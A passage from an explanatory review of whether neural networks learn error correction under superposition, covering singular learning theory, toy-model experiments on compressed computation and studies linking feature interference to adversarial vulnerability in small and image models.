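| 2 | 5 | about 10ε³ | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 7 | about 35ε⁴ | 1/8 | 1/5 |

A low λ is not by itself a sign of error correction. Murfet and Troiani worked through a small program that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A, and no part of it corrects errors. Its space of possible errors has 30 dimensions, but to second order the loss rises in only four of them. Most of the other 26 are flat because a single misreading there doesn't change the program's output on the inputs tested, and two are flat because the effects of different errors cancel.

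### When protection pays

The vote needs code of its own, and errors in that code can also spoil the output. Suppose one voting routine of v symbols protects k other symbols against single misreadings, and nothing protects the routine. Without the routine, the k symbols contribute k/2 to λ. With it, the total is

k/4 + v/2,

so protection lowers λ only if k is greater than 2v.

A ten-symbol routine lowers λ only if it protects more than 20 symbols. If it protects 30, λ falls from 15 to 12.5. With a million examples, and ignoring constant factors, this shifts the odds in favour of the protected program by a factor of 10¹⁵. If it protects only 15, λ rises from 7.5 to 8.75, and the odds are about 30 million to one against protection. Voting over more reads further reduces what the protected symbols add to λ, but the routine itself still adds v/2, so a routine longer than the code it protects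 never lowers λ. The theory therefore favours correction that many parts of a computation share.

No routine can correct certain errors. For example, if the machine writes the wrong answer in its last step, no later step can fix it. Murfet and Troiani therefore prove their bound for a chosen set of errors, assuming everything else works perfectly, and make no claim about λ when all errors are possible. They add that majority voting may help if something protects the voting mechanism itself.

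The vote also relies on the machine's errors being independent each time it reads the symbol, whereas a slightly wrong weight in a neural network is wrong in the same way every time the network uses it. Three separate copies of the symbol would avoid this problem, but each copy has its own probability of error. In the same model, a vote over three copies contributes 3/4 to λ, which is worse than one unprotected symbol.

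A network can use a clamp instead. Suppose a neuron computes a reading from 1,000 inputs that vary independently, and the reading should be exactly 0 or 1. If later layers use the reading directly, every weight matters, and the 1,000 weights contribute 500 to λ. If a clamp first rounds the reading to 0 or 1, small changes to these weights have no effect, so the weights contribute nothing. The clamp's two neurons have six parameters in total, which add at most 3. This assumes that the two neurons receive only this reading. In a fully connected layer, they would also have a weight for every other neuron in the previous layer, and those weights could add as much to λ as the clamp removes. So the argument carries over to networks, but whether a clamp lowers λ depends on how its neurons are connected.

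### From weight errors to activation errors

The learning coefficient concerns changes to weights, whereas interference changes activations. A short calculation connects the two. A neuron with inputs a, weights w and bias b first computes its preactivation, w·a + b, and then applies the ReLU. Add independent noise with variance σ² to each weight. The noise in weight i changes the preactivation by that noise times aᵢ, which has variance σ²aᵢ². Summing over the inputs gives a total variance of

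σ²(a₁² + a₂² + … ) = σ²‖a‖².

Noise in a layer's weights therefore reaches later layers as noise in the activations. If a solution tolerates errors in an early layer's weights, the later layers must either be insensitive to the resulting activation errors or remove them. So if training favours solutions that survive weight changes, it also favours, to some extent, computations that survive activation noise.

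However, a solution can tolerate small weight changes without tolerating interference, which is a much larger disturbance. In the earlier example, 20 active features in 1,000 dimensions give an activation vector of length 4.5 and interference of about 0.14. A reading vector of length 1 has weights of typical size 0.032. Weight noise would match the interference only if σ were also about 0.032, as large as the weights themselves. Noise a tenth as large produces an error of only 0.014. A clamp tolerates both small weight changes and interference because it is flat up to a quarter, but a computation that is only slightly flat near its normal activations may not.

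Weight noise resembles interference in that a fixed change to a neuron's weights makes each active feature add a small error to the reading, just as an overlap between two feature directions does. But independent weight noise causes a different error in each copy of a neuron, whereas interference causes the same error in all of them. A network could therefore become robust to weight noise by duplicating neurons and still be vulnerable to interference.

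Conversely, a network whose overlaps and biases precisely cancel its own interference handles that interference well but may be very sensitive to changes in its weights.

### Robustness without superposition

None of this requires features to overlap. The majority vote protects a single symbol, and the clamp works just as well when every feature has its own dimension. So if networks compute robustly, the free energy argument is an alternative explanation to interference.

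In the formula, uncorrected interference raises the loss L by making outputs less accurate, while sensitivity to weight changes raises λ. Suppose a correction mechanism lowers the loss by 0.001 per example and λ by 10. With a million examples, the first change lowers the free energy by 1,000 and the second by 138. With 10,000 examples, the reductions are 10 and 92. If interference measurably raises the loss, that effect should therefore matter more than the effect on λ once there are enough data. If correction makes no difference to the loss, training can favour it only because it lowers λ.

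They also differ in how crowding should affect robustness. If interference is the main cause, more crowded networks should be more robust. If λ is the main cause, networks with room to spare should be robust too, perhaps more so, because they have enough neurons for simple clamps.

Both causes could also work together, and robustness could even come before superposition, the reverse of what the interference hypothesis assumes. Bushnaq and Mendel's construction for packing many circuits into one network requires circuits that already tolerate noise. If training favours such circuits because they have low λ, their tolerance may make superposition possible. Finding robustness and superposition in the same network would then not show that superposition came first.

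### Does the theory describe trained networks?

One objection is that neural networks don't learn by Bayesian updating. The posterior depends only on each region's volume and loss, not on how hard the region is to reach, but gradient descent follows a single path and can get stuck. In the toy model, the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon as the number of examples grows, but Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent do so.

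They did find a looser correspondence. Training paused at the same kinds of solutions that dominate the posterior, and it moved from solutions with high loss and low λ to ones with low loss and high λ, so they conjecture that each sudden transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, later tested whether changes in free energy predict how long a transition takes. In small networks that learned modular addition, the expected trend appeared but explained little of the variation. In 60 toy models of superposition, the direction of the trend depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

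Even a close match in such models would not show that gradient descent favours error correction. Murfet wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether neural network training favours it, and gave as a possible example backup attention heads, which take over when other heads fail. The later theorem is about Turing machines and does not settle the question. Murfet and Troiani also note that their results depend on how errors enter the computation, and that the smaller terms in the free energy may matter a lot for programs.

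Another objection is that small changes to the loss can eliminate the low values of λ. Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts Watanabe's theorem but argues that real networks rarely meet its conditions. A loss of exactly w⁴ gives λ = 1/4, but adding even a tiny multiple of w² raises λ to 1/2. Real networks approximate their targets imperfectly, so terms like this are nearly always present. In the worst case, the number of examples needed for the formula to be accurate may also grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

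For the majority vote, the argument still holds approximately unless the number of examples is very large. Suppose the voting routine is slightly faulty, so that the output is wrong with probability 0.001ε + 3ε². Strictly, λ is now 1/2, so the vote no longer lowers it. But the first term is larger only when ε is below about 0.0003, where the loss is below about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Since n examples are enough to distinguish losses that differ by roughly 1/n, it would take about two trillion examples to detect the fault. With fewer, the program behaves as though λ were 1/4.

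Two theoretical results support this reply. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) bounds the total prediction error of Bayesian learning on any finite number of examples. The bound depends on the volume of weights whose outputs match those of a good solution to within some tolerance, so nearly flat directions count too. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) analyzes the usual way to estimate λ, which is to add noise to the trained weights while pulling them back towards their trained values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. It proves, under certain assumptions, that patterns in the data weaker than some threshold don't affect the estimate. A temperature setting controls how far the weights move, and so how much detail the estimate reflects.

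Vaintrob's examples suggest that this reply has limits. It works for the faulty vote because there is a wide gap between the large effect and the small one. When a weight matrix from a real network is split into two smaller factors, the relevant quantities fall off gradually, as a power law, with no gap below which the rest can be treated as zero. By Vaintrob's account, the formula then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong. In modular addition, the leading term comes from the number of neurons, each with weights that follow a fixed random distribution, rather than from the neighbourhood of any one solution. Vaintrob still values the measurements as facts about free energy in general, but not as confirmation of Watanabe's formula. This may be enough for the question of robustness, since the basic argument depends only on robust solutions occupying more volume. The exact fractions,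 such as 1/4 for a protected symbol, are much less likely to carry over to large networks.

Estimates of λ are fairly accurate where the true value is known. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) matched theoretical values in linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. In small linear networks, Lakkapragada found that λ depended on the network's rank much as theory predicts, though the fitted coefficients were about 13% too low.

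Lakkapragada's estimates for polynomials were also too low, and more so when the inputs covered a narrower range. This may be because some coefficients hardly affect the output. If inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x¹⁰⁰⁰ by 1 changes the output by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. The estimate treats such a coefficient as having no effect, although in exact arithmetic it has one. This reason is more likely than Lakkapragada's explanation that different polynomials can agree on a limited range, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

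The same property limits what we can learn about error correction from an estimate of λ. A weight lowers the estimate if the network hardly uses it or if a later layer corrects the errors it causes. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to disturb activations that the network uses and check whether later layers restore them.

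## Small trained networks: do they learn to compute despite interference?

Neither the constructions nor singular learning theory shows that training finds weights that compute in superposition. Researchers can test this in small networks, where they can often work out the learned mechanism from the weights. The most studied example computed in superposition only after researchers changed the loss, although it had at first seemed to do so with the original loss.

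### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

To test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space*) trained a network with a single layer of 50 ReLU neurons on 100 sparse features. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. For each feature x, the network had to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carried x past the neurons to the output, so the 50 neurons had to supply the 100 ReLUs.

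The obvious solution assigns one feature to each of the 50 neurons and ignores the other 50 features. An ignored feature adds a loss of ReLU(x)² whenever it is active, which averages 1/6, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a loss of about 0.06 and treated all the features roughly alike, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used the network again to test a newer method.

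Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a flaw in the task. The neurons don't receive the features directly. A fixed random matrix first gives each feature a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the transpose of that matrix reads the features back out at the end. There is room for 100 perpendicular directions in this space, but random ones overlap by about 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivers each x together with small amounts of the other active features, and the neurons have to cancel these as well. Their real target is

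y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

This extra work makes a lower loss possible. A likely reason is that M strengthens the target along some combinations of features and weakens it along others, so 50 neurons can handle the 50 strongest combinations and lose little on the rest. The learned weights fit this explanation, since the neurons mostly read from and write to those 50 combinations. But Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the network. Weights they derived from M alone achieved a loss below 0.083 but did not match the trained network.

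Their other tests are easier to interpret. The advantage disappeared when they set M to zero. It returned with a random M and grew with the typical size of M's entries until that size reached about 0.03. When they trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it, the loss immediately rose to 0.083 or higher. This counts against Braun and colleagues' suspicion that the residual connection merely helped training reach a good solution, because the network would then have kept its advantage. Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single runs without error bars, but the tests agree, and they leave little reason to think that the original network computed 100 ReLUs.

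### Why the loss matters

A simplified linear example shows why training might ignore half the features even though features can share neurons. Suppose a network has 50 neurons for 100 features, and one feature is active at strength 1. If the network handles 50 features and ignores the other 50, its output is exactly right when the active feature is one it handles and wrong by 1 otherwise, so the average squared error is 0.5. If all 100 features instead share the neurons as evenly as possible, the best linear readout gives 0.5 for the active feature and errors of about 0.05 for each of the other 99. The active feature contributes 0.25 to the squared error and the others together contribute about 0.25, so sharing does not reduce the total.

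When the loss is the fourth power of the error, ignoring half the features still gives an average loss of 0.5, but sharing gives only about 0.06, because many small errors add much less to the loss than one large one.

In the toy model that only stores features, sharing lowers the loss even under squared error. The results probably differ because the ReLUs are in different places. The storage model applies a ReLU to each output, which removes small false readings. Here the 50 ReLUs come before the readout, so nothing filters the 100 outputs.

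Lucius Bushnaq, one of the original network's designers, drew a similar conclusion in a comment on a 2025 post, the first version of Bhagat and colleagues' work. Bushnaq argued that a network computing in superposition does many things at low precision, so a task that scores many continuous outputs by squared error is a poor place to look for such computation. Bushnaq proposed using labels that are more discrete, a loss that punishes outliers more, or a computation in several steps, where later steps depend on many imprecise intermediate results.

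Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried the second of these in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, and credit Bushnaq for it in a post about the work. They removed the residual connection, so that the target was ReLU(x), and made each feature active with probability 0.02. The network computed the ReLU of only 50 of the 100 features when trained on squared error, but computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the average fourth power of the error.

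They measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. If half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error, the ratio is 1. Squared error gave 0.999. Every higher exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave between 0.028 and 0.046, with almost no variation across ten runs. The best comparison network without superposition computes half the features exactly and adds a constant to the outputs of the others. Its fourth-power loss is about 26 times that of the trained network.

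### The learned code

In the trained network, each feature strongly excites five to seven of the 50 neurons (its codeword), with weights of about 0.34, and slightly inhibits all the others, with weights of about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, but two codewords share only about 0.6 neurons on average.

When a single feature is active with a positive value, the neurons in its codeword fire and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. The output layer then recovers the feature from the pattern. Its weights are almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the linear map that comes closest to undoing them. (The cosine similarity between the two is 0.996.)

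Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this account by taking the activations that one feature produces and putting them on the neurons of another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output. So the output layer identifies a feature by which neurons fire, almost regardless of their relative strengths.

Given the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the output. A network built from the codewords and these numbers has 1.13 times the trained network's loss. The particular codewords don't matter much, since an artificial code with five neurons per feature, equal use of all neurons and small overlaps gives 1.12 times the loss. Random codewords with no limit on their overlaps give 1.9 times the loss, which suggests that training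 keeps interference down partly by avoiding large overlaps. The resulting code resembles the random codes of Hänni and colleagues.

The trained network also makes its outputs too small, giving about 0.81 when a feature has the value 1. This reduces the total loss because codewords overlap, so every active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones. Suppose an output of 1 comes with leaks of 0.13 into 50 other outputs. The fourth powers of these leaks add up to 0.014. If the network scales everything down to 0.81, the leaks contribute only 0.006 and the error of 0.19 in the correct output adds 0.001, so the total falls by almost half.

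So training can produce a network that computes in superposition and limits interference through its choice of codewords, a threshold and smaller outputs. But this is weak evidence for error correction. In the main version, the features reach the neurons separately and without noise, so all the interference arises within the layer, and no later layer has to use the imperfect results.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained versions whose inputs are in superposition. Their measure of uneven errors rose to 0.20 with 100 features in 50 dimensions, and was 0.06 with 1,000 features in 500 dimensions and 500 neurons. The networks still handled all the features, though less evenly in the 100-feature case. Since nobody has analyzed the weights of these versions, we don't know whether they remove the errors in their inputs or pass them on.

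### Rare errors instead of small ones

Language models are usually trained with cross-entropy, not the fourth power of the error. Cross-entropy penalises a model for giving low probability to the token that comes next. Gibson's experiment in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026) is closer to this, because it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that the network can't change. The input is a small set of tokens, each with a random positive strength, and the network has to give these tokens equal probability and all others none. The vocabulary is much larger than the network's width.

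This network also learned a binary code, in which each token has its own small set of neurons. Gibson compares it to a Bloom filter, a data structure that records a set of items by marking a few positions for each one. An item counts as present if all its positions are marked. The filter never misses an item in the set, but it gives a false positive for an absent item if other items have between them marked all its positions.

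Suppose each token activates 10 of 200 neurons and the input contains 10 tokens. Together they activate about 40% of the neurons, so the chance that they activate all 10 neurons of a given other token is about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, that gives about one false positive per input. If both the number of neurons and the number per token double, the chance falls to 0.4²⁰, and a false positive occurs on only about one input in 10,000. By contrast, doubling the width reduces the typical interference between random directions by only 30%.

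The trained network's mistakes fit this account. On most inputs, it gives nearly all the probability to the right tokens. Occasionally one wrong token gets as much probability as each right one, and in the cases Gibson examined, the input tokens covered all of that token's neurons. Such errors tend to occur together, because input tokens that share few neurons with one another cover more of the network, which brings many wrong tokens close to a full match at once.

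Li and colleagues proved a related result for threshold units that compute the AND of every pair of features. Because many units depend on the same few readings, a rare bad input can cause many errors. With well-chosen thresholds and few enough active features, a network needs only half as much width to get every output right on nearly all inputs as it needs to make the average number of errors vanish. The amount of interference a network can tolerate therefore depends on both the size of the errors and how the loss counts them.

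Gibson's network contains something like error correction. Before the hidden layer, the values on the covered neurons vary widely, because the tokens have different strengths and some share neurons. The hidden layer compresses these values into a narrow range. But the task directly requires this, since the network has to give equal probabilities whatever the tokens' strengths. The mechanism Gibson reconstructed also predicts worse performance than the network achieves, so the explanation is incomplete.

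Training can also produce dense solutions. In *Compressed Computation*, the dense network that Newgas trained on the ANDs of all pairs spreads each computation over as many neurons as possible. This reduces the error by averaging, so the network tolerates interference without correcting it. According to *Computation in Superposition*, a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names used only part of the mechanism that the researchers had designed by hand. The form of robustness seems to depend on the task and the loss, so results from one network are weak evidence about what a language model would learn.

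### A network trained to remove noise

Dmitry Vaintrob, a co-author of the construction with correction layers, tested in January 2026 whether a network can learn to do what those layers do. The input is a vector with two or three ones among thousands of zeros, plus a little Gaussian noise on every coordinate. The network has to return the vector without the noise. The network in the main example has 3,072 inputs but only 1,024 hidden neurons, so it has to deal with interference between features as well as the added noise.

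Ordinary squared error doesn't work here because nearly all the outputs should be zero, so a network that always returns zero removes the noise almost perfectly but is useless. Vaintrob changed the loss to discourage this all-zero solution. The hidden neurons also use an unusual activation function, tanh(x)³, which is flat near zero and for large inputs. An input of 0.1 gives an output of 0.001, and one of 1.5 gives 0.74, so each neuron suppresses small errors even before training.

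Vaintrob compared this network with one that has more hidden neurons than inputs and the same total number of weights. The weights in that second network settled on five values. The weights in the first network formed similar clusters, with input weights near zero or near 1.5 in size, but were scattered irregularly within each cluster.

The scatter comes from superposition, not from the data, because the task treats all features alike and training examples are effectively unlimited. With 3,072 features in 1,024 dimensions, training has to settle on one of many about equally good arrangements of positive, negative and near-zero weights, in which some features overlap more than others. Each weight then shifts slightly to compensate for the particular overlaps around it. Vaintrob calls this frustration, the physics term for a system that can't satisfy all its local constraints at once.

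Someone looking for correction in a trained network may therefore find weights that look partly random even though they do a simple, uniform job, because each is adjusted to its own neighbours. This account is preliminary. Vaintrob's theory predicts Gaussian scatter within each cluster, but in some clusters the scatter visibly isn't Gaussian. Another version of the network used a more common loss and replaced ReLU with GELU, a similar but smooth function found in many language models. It learned a more complicated arrangement that the simplest form of the theory doesn't cover.

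The experiment shows that gradient descent can find weights that remove noise in superposition. But the training target is the clean vector, so any network that does well on this task has to remove noise. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and its loss does not directly measure the accuracy of its intermediate values. For the hypothesis to hold, the model would have to learn to correct noise because doing so improves its final output.

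### How much does training add?

A learned code that copes well with interference is not necessarily an achievement of training, since a random code may cope almost as well. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, by Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, makes this comparison. The lower bound on the overlap between directions also limits any linear readout. For F features in d dimensions, the average squared interference, relative to the signal, is at least

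(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

With 100 features and 50 neurons, this floor corresponds to a typical error of 0.10. Random codes come within 2% of it even at this small size, and much closer in larger layers. Closeness to the floor is therefore weak evidence that training finds an efficient arrangement, though some researchers had taken it as a sign of one.

A code can even reach the floor exactly and be useless. If it assigns two features to each of 50 perpendicular directions, its average interference is as low as possible, but no readout can tell apart the two features that share a direction. Reaching the floor only requires that the features share the available space evenly.

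A more informative measure is how many features can be active before a weighted sum and a threshold stop working for at least one feature on at least one input. Borobia and colleagues computed this limit for small networks with twice as many features as neurons:

| Neurons | Trained on fourth-power loss | Untrained random code | Trained on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
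| 100 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 1.1 |

The loss again makes the largest difference. Training with squared error leaves some features with directions so weak that they become unreadable once a second feature is active. Fourth-power training does better than a random code at every width, but only by one to two active features, and the advantage shrinks from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. All the networks had the same number of training steps, so the largest ones may have needed more. These limits describe the worst input, and a typical input with the same number of active features would cause fewer problems. Even so, any code with well-spread directions has most of this robustness.

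Borobia and colleagues made the same measurements on 40 sets of directions from language models, most of them from sparse autoencoders. All 40 had more interference than random directions would, by 0.6% to 20%. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model were within 0.7% of the floor, so the excess in that model's autoencoders comes from something the model learned. If interference were purely harmful, we might expect training to push it down to the random level or below.

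### Interference that helps

One possible explanation is that some interference is useful. In the toy models so far, features occur independently, so one feature's contribution to another's reading carries no information. In real text, many features occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their model gave correlated features perpendicular directions if there was room, and otherwise tended to place them close together.

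Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this with real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occur in each passage of Wikipedia articles, and trained a version of the toy storage model to compress and reconstruct these lists. The words are the features, so the researchers know exactly what the network should represent, and the correlations between the words come from real language.

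Two words that always occur together illustrate the basic effect. If both have the same direction, with length 1/√2, then when they are present each word's reading gets 0.5 from the word itself and 0.5 from interference by its partner, so both readings are exactly 1. This arrangement also needs smaller weights, since the squared lengths add up to 1 instead of 2. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours it. In the experiments, such arrangements were most common with weight decay or with very few dimensions.

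In the trained network, "December" adds to the reading of "Christmas". The effect is much stronger for "Beatles", which the network hardly reconstructs when it is the only word in the input. In real passages, the network reconstructs "Beatles" fairly well, and the other words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contain it.

Related words can also occur in a passage that doesn't mention the Beatles, and then their contributions would produce a false reading. A negative bias and the ReLU remove most of these false readings. The network therefore uses interference as evidence and also filters it out, sometimes for the same feature.

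This complicates the hypothesis. Some interference improves the readings, so the total amount doesn't measure how much error a network has to handle, and a layer that reset every reading to what the feature's own activity justifies would throw away useful information. Training on correlated features should therefore favour correction that removes only the contributions the context doesn't support. However, Prieto and colleagues only study storage, and their network doesn't compute anything new from the words, so it is an open question whether helpful interference stays helpful over several layers of computation.

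### What a deeper network would have to show

None of these experiments tests the strongest argument for error correction, which is that errors grow from layer to layer. In a network with a single layer of computation, the final outputs only need to be good enough to keep the loss low. Training can achieve this by spreading errors thinly, shrinking the outputs or allowing a rare false positive, and no later layer needs a clean signal. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ask whether deeper networks would develop anything like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

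Bushnaq's third suggestion, a computation in several steps, would address this. The network would need several layers, each with fewer neurons than features, and a task in which later steps depend on many earlier results. The loss should apply only to the final output, and the experimenters should add no noise, so that all errors come from the network's own interference. They could then take readings of known features after each layer. If the network corrects errors, the readings should move closer to their proper values at some layers, even though the loss doesn't directly measure the accuracy of intermediate values.

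The chain would also have to be long enough, because a single threshold at the end can remove the errors that build up in a short one. We would learn little from a three-layer network that learned no correction, but a six-layer network could solve the task reliably only if it corrected its errors or kept them from growing.

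## Experiments that vary superposition or noise

None of the networks discussed so far shows whether interference causes robustness. Several groups have run experiments that come closer to testing this. Some varied superposition and measured how easily an attacker could fool the network. Others added noise during training and looked at how the network's representation changed. At first sight, the results count against the hypothesis, since networks with more superposition were easier to fool and at least one kind of training noise reduced superposition.

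### How small leaks add up

Suppose an attacker changes the strength of each input feature j by a small amount δⱼ. In the toy model, the reading of feature i, before the bias and the ReLU, then changes by

δᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)δⱼ.

If all the directions are perpendicular, only the first term is left, and the attacker can raise the reading of feature i only by making feature i more present. If the directions overlap, the attacker can leave feature i alone and change every other feature in proportion to its overlap with i. Each leak then pushes the reading the same way. For m random directions in d dimensions and a total change of length ε, the leaks add up to about

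ε√(m/d).

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, a change of length 0.16 is enough to raise an absent feature's reading to 0.5. This change is 3.5% of the length of an input with 20 active features, and it alters each of the other features by only about 0.0016.

Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of the features to test whether superposition makes a model more vulnerable to adversarial examples. As the features became sparser and the model represented more of them, its vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are good explanations that don't involve it.

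Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with a more standard attack, which follows the gradient of the loss. They trained 30 models with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied the probability that a feature is present from 1 to 0.1. The attack could change an input by up to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. The arrangement of the overlaps therefore seems to matter as well as their amount.

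Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs on which the models are attacked, which is a weakness of this design. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparse models look less vulnerable, because fewer of their ReLUs are on and able to pass an attack along. They also ran the experiment in reverse, using adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs as well as clean ones. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension and were harder to fool. They were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, which again suggests that the arrangement matters.

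### More classes in the same width

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled more directly how crowded the features were. Their network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into a few dimensions and must output the class with the most evidence. The input determines the correct class, so they could check that an attack had caused an error rather than changed the correct class.

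In this network, the most efficient way to make class b overtake class a is to change the input in proportion to

Wᵀ(w_b − w_a),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_a and w_b are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The attack therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, by amounts that depend on how their directions overlap with these two. A standard attack algorithm that knows nothing about this formula found nearly the same changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

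The share of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack fell steeply as the number of classes per dimension rose:

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 92% |
| 2 | 76% | 87% |
| 3 | 31% | 59% |
| 4 | 11% | 34% |

The added classes are unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy down each column, even though choosing among more classes is harder. With ten classes in five dimensions, the network got 87% right, but with eight classes in two dimensions it got only 11% right. The wider network also has more weights, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate superposition.

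The overlaps depend on the data too. When the classes occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and an attack designed for one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When the data made neighbouring classes occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and an attack designed for one fooled another 98% of the time. Something similar may explain why interventions Gong et al. derived from two small language models also worked on larger ones.

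### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images, with a narrow layer just before the final readout. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, they varied the width of this layer from two dimensions to ten. At two dimensions, the overlaps between the class directions predicted very well how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at (a correlation of 0.89). At ten dimensions, they predicted little (0.16). But the attacks were about equally successful at every width:

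| Dimensions | Accuracy on clean images | On corrupted images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat last column as evidence that low capacity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability. The same result also shows that giving every class its own dimension in the last layer doesn't protect the network. Attackers can use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, and the experiment didn't change the earlier layers or any superposition in them. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, and that other causes can do so too.

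The column for corrupted images is more relevant to noise-robust computation, because corruptions such as blur, static and fog are not chosen to fool this particular network. At all four widths, the network keeps between 85% and 87% of its clean accuracy, so crowding the last layer made it neither more nor less tolerant of these corruptions. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because only a linear readout follows the narrow layer, and no later layer could have learned to correct anything.

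Gorton and Lewis had no way to set the amount of superposition in a real image model, so they varied robustness instead. They compared versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that had received adversarial training of different strengths on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately with the same number of active features. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes activations vary mainly along a few directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

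Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can raise or lower a network's effective number of features. They also used sparse autoencoders, but to estimate this number, which is high when many features share the total activation evenly and low when a few dominate. Adversarial training increased the number by up to a factor of two in classifiers with two classes, and reduced it by up to 60% in those with ten. The number tended to rise in wide networks and fall in narrow ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late layers.

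Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads a network with spare capacity to add features that help it resist attacks, but leads a network without spare capacity to drop some of its features. ImageNet is a far harder task than CIFAR-10, so the networks that Gorton and Lewis studied may lack spare capacity, which would make the two results consistent. Superposition can therefore rise or fall as robustness increases. But adversarial training changes both in these experiments, so we can learn little from them about what interference does by itself.

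### Typical noise and chosen perturbations

The hypothesis concerns errors like those that ordinary inputs produce, whereas an attacker picks the worst error available. The difference is enormous. Take the earlier example of random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and change the input features by a total length of 0.16, either at random or in the way that best raises the reading of one chosen feature without touching that feature itself:

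| Features | Effect of a random change | Effect of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (perpendicular) | 0.005 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.006 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.51 |
| 50,000 | 0.005 | 1.13 |

A random change has about the same tiny effect however many features there are, because its leaks have random signs and mostly cancel. The attack's effect grows with the square root of the number of features.

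Error correction can remove small random changes and still fail against an attack. A clamp that resets readings below 0.25 to zero removes a random change of 0.005. But with 10,000 features, an attack of length 0.24 raises the reading of an absent feature to about 0.76. The clamp then rounds that reading up to exactly 1, so later layers receive a clean signal for a feature that isn't there.

So a network could learn to correct errors because its features interfere, and therefore tolerate typical noise very well, yet still become easier to attack as more features share its dimensions. The adversarial experiments show that interference makes networks more vulnerable to worst-case perturbations, but they don't settle whether it also causes them to learn noise-robust computations.

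Real image models show the same contrast. Stevinson and colleagues collected images that a large vision transformer classified correctly but misclassified after an attack changed each pixel value by at most 2%. When they added random noise to the original images instead, the model still classified 98% of them correctly.

### What noise does during training

If interference pushes networks towards robust computation, noise added during training might do the same, and experimenters can control it much more easily. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons to remove Gaussian noise they had added to image data. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons were active on any one input.

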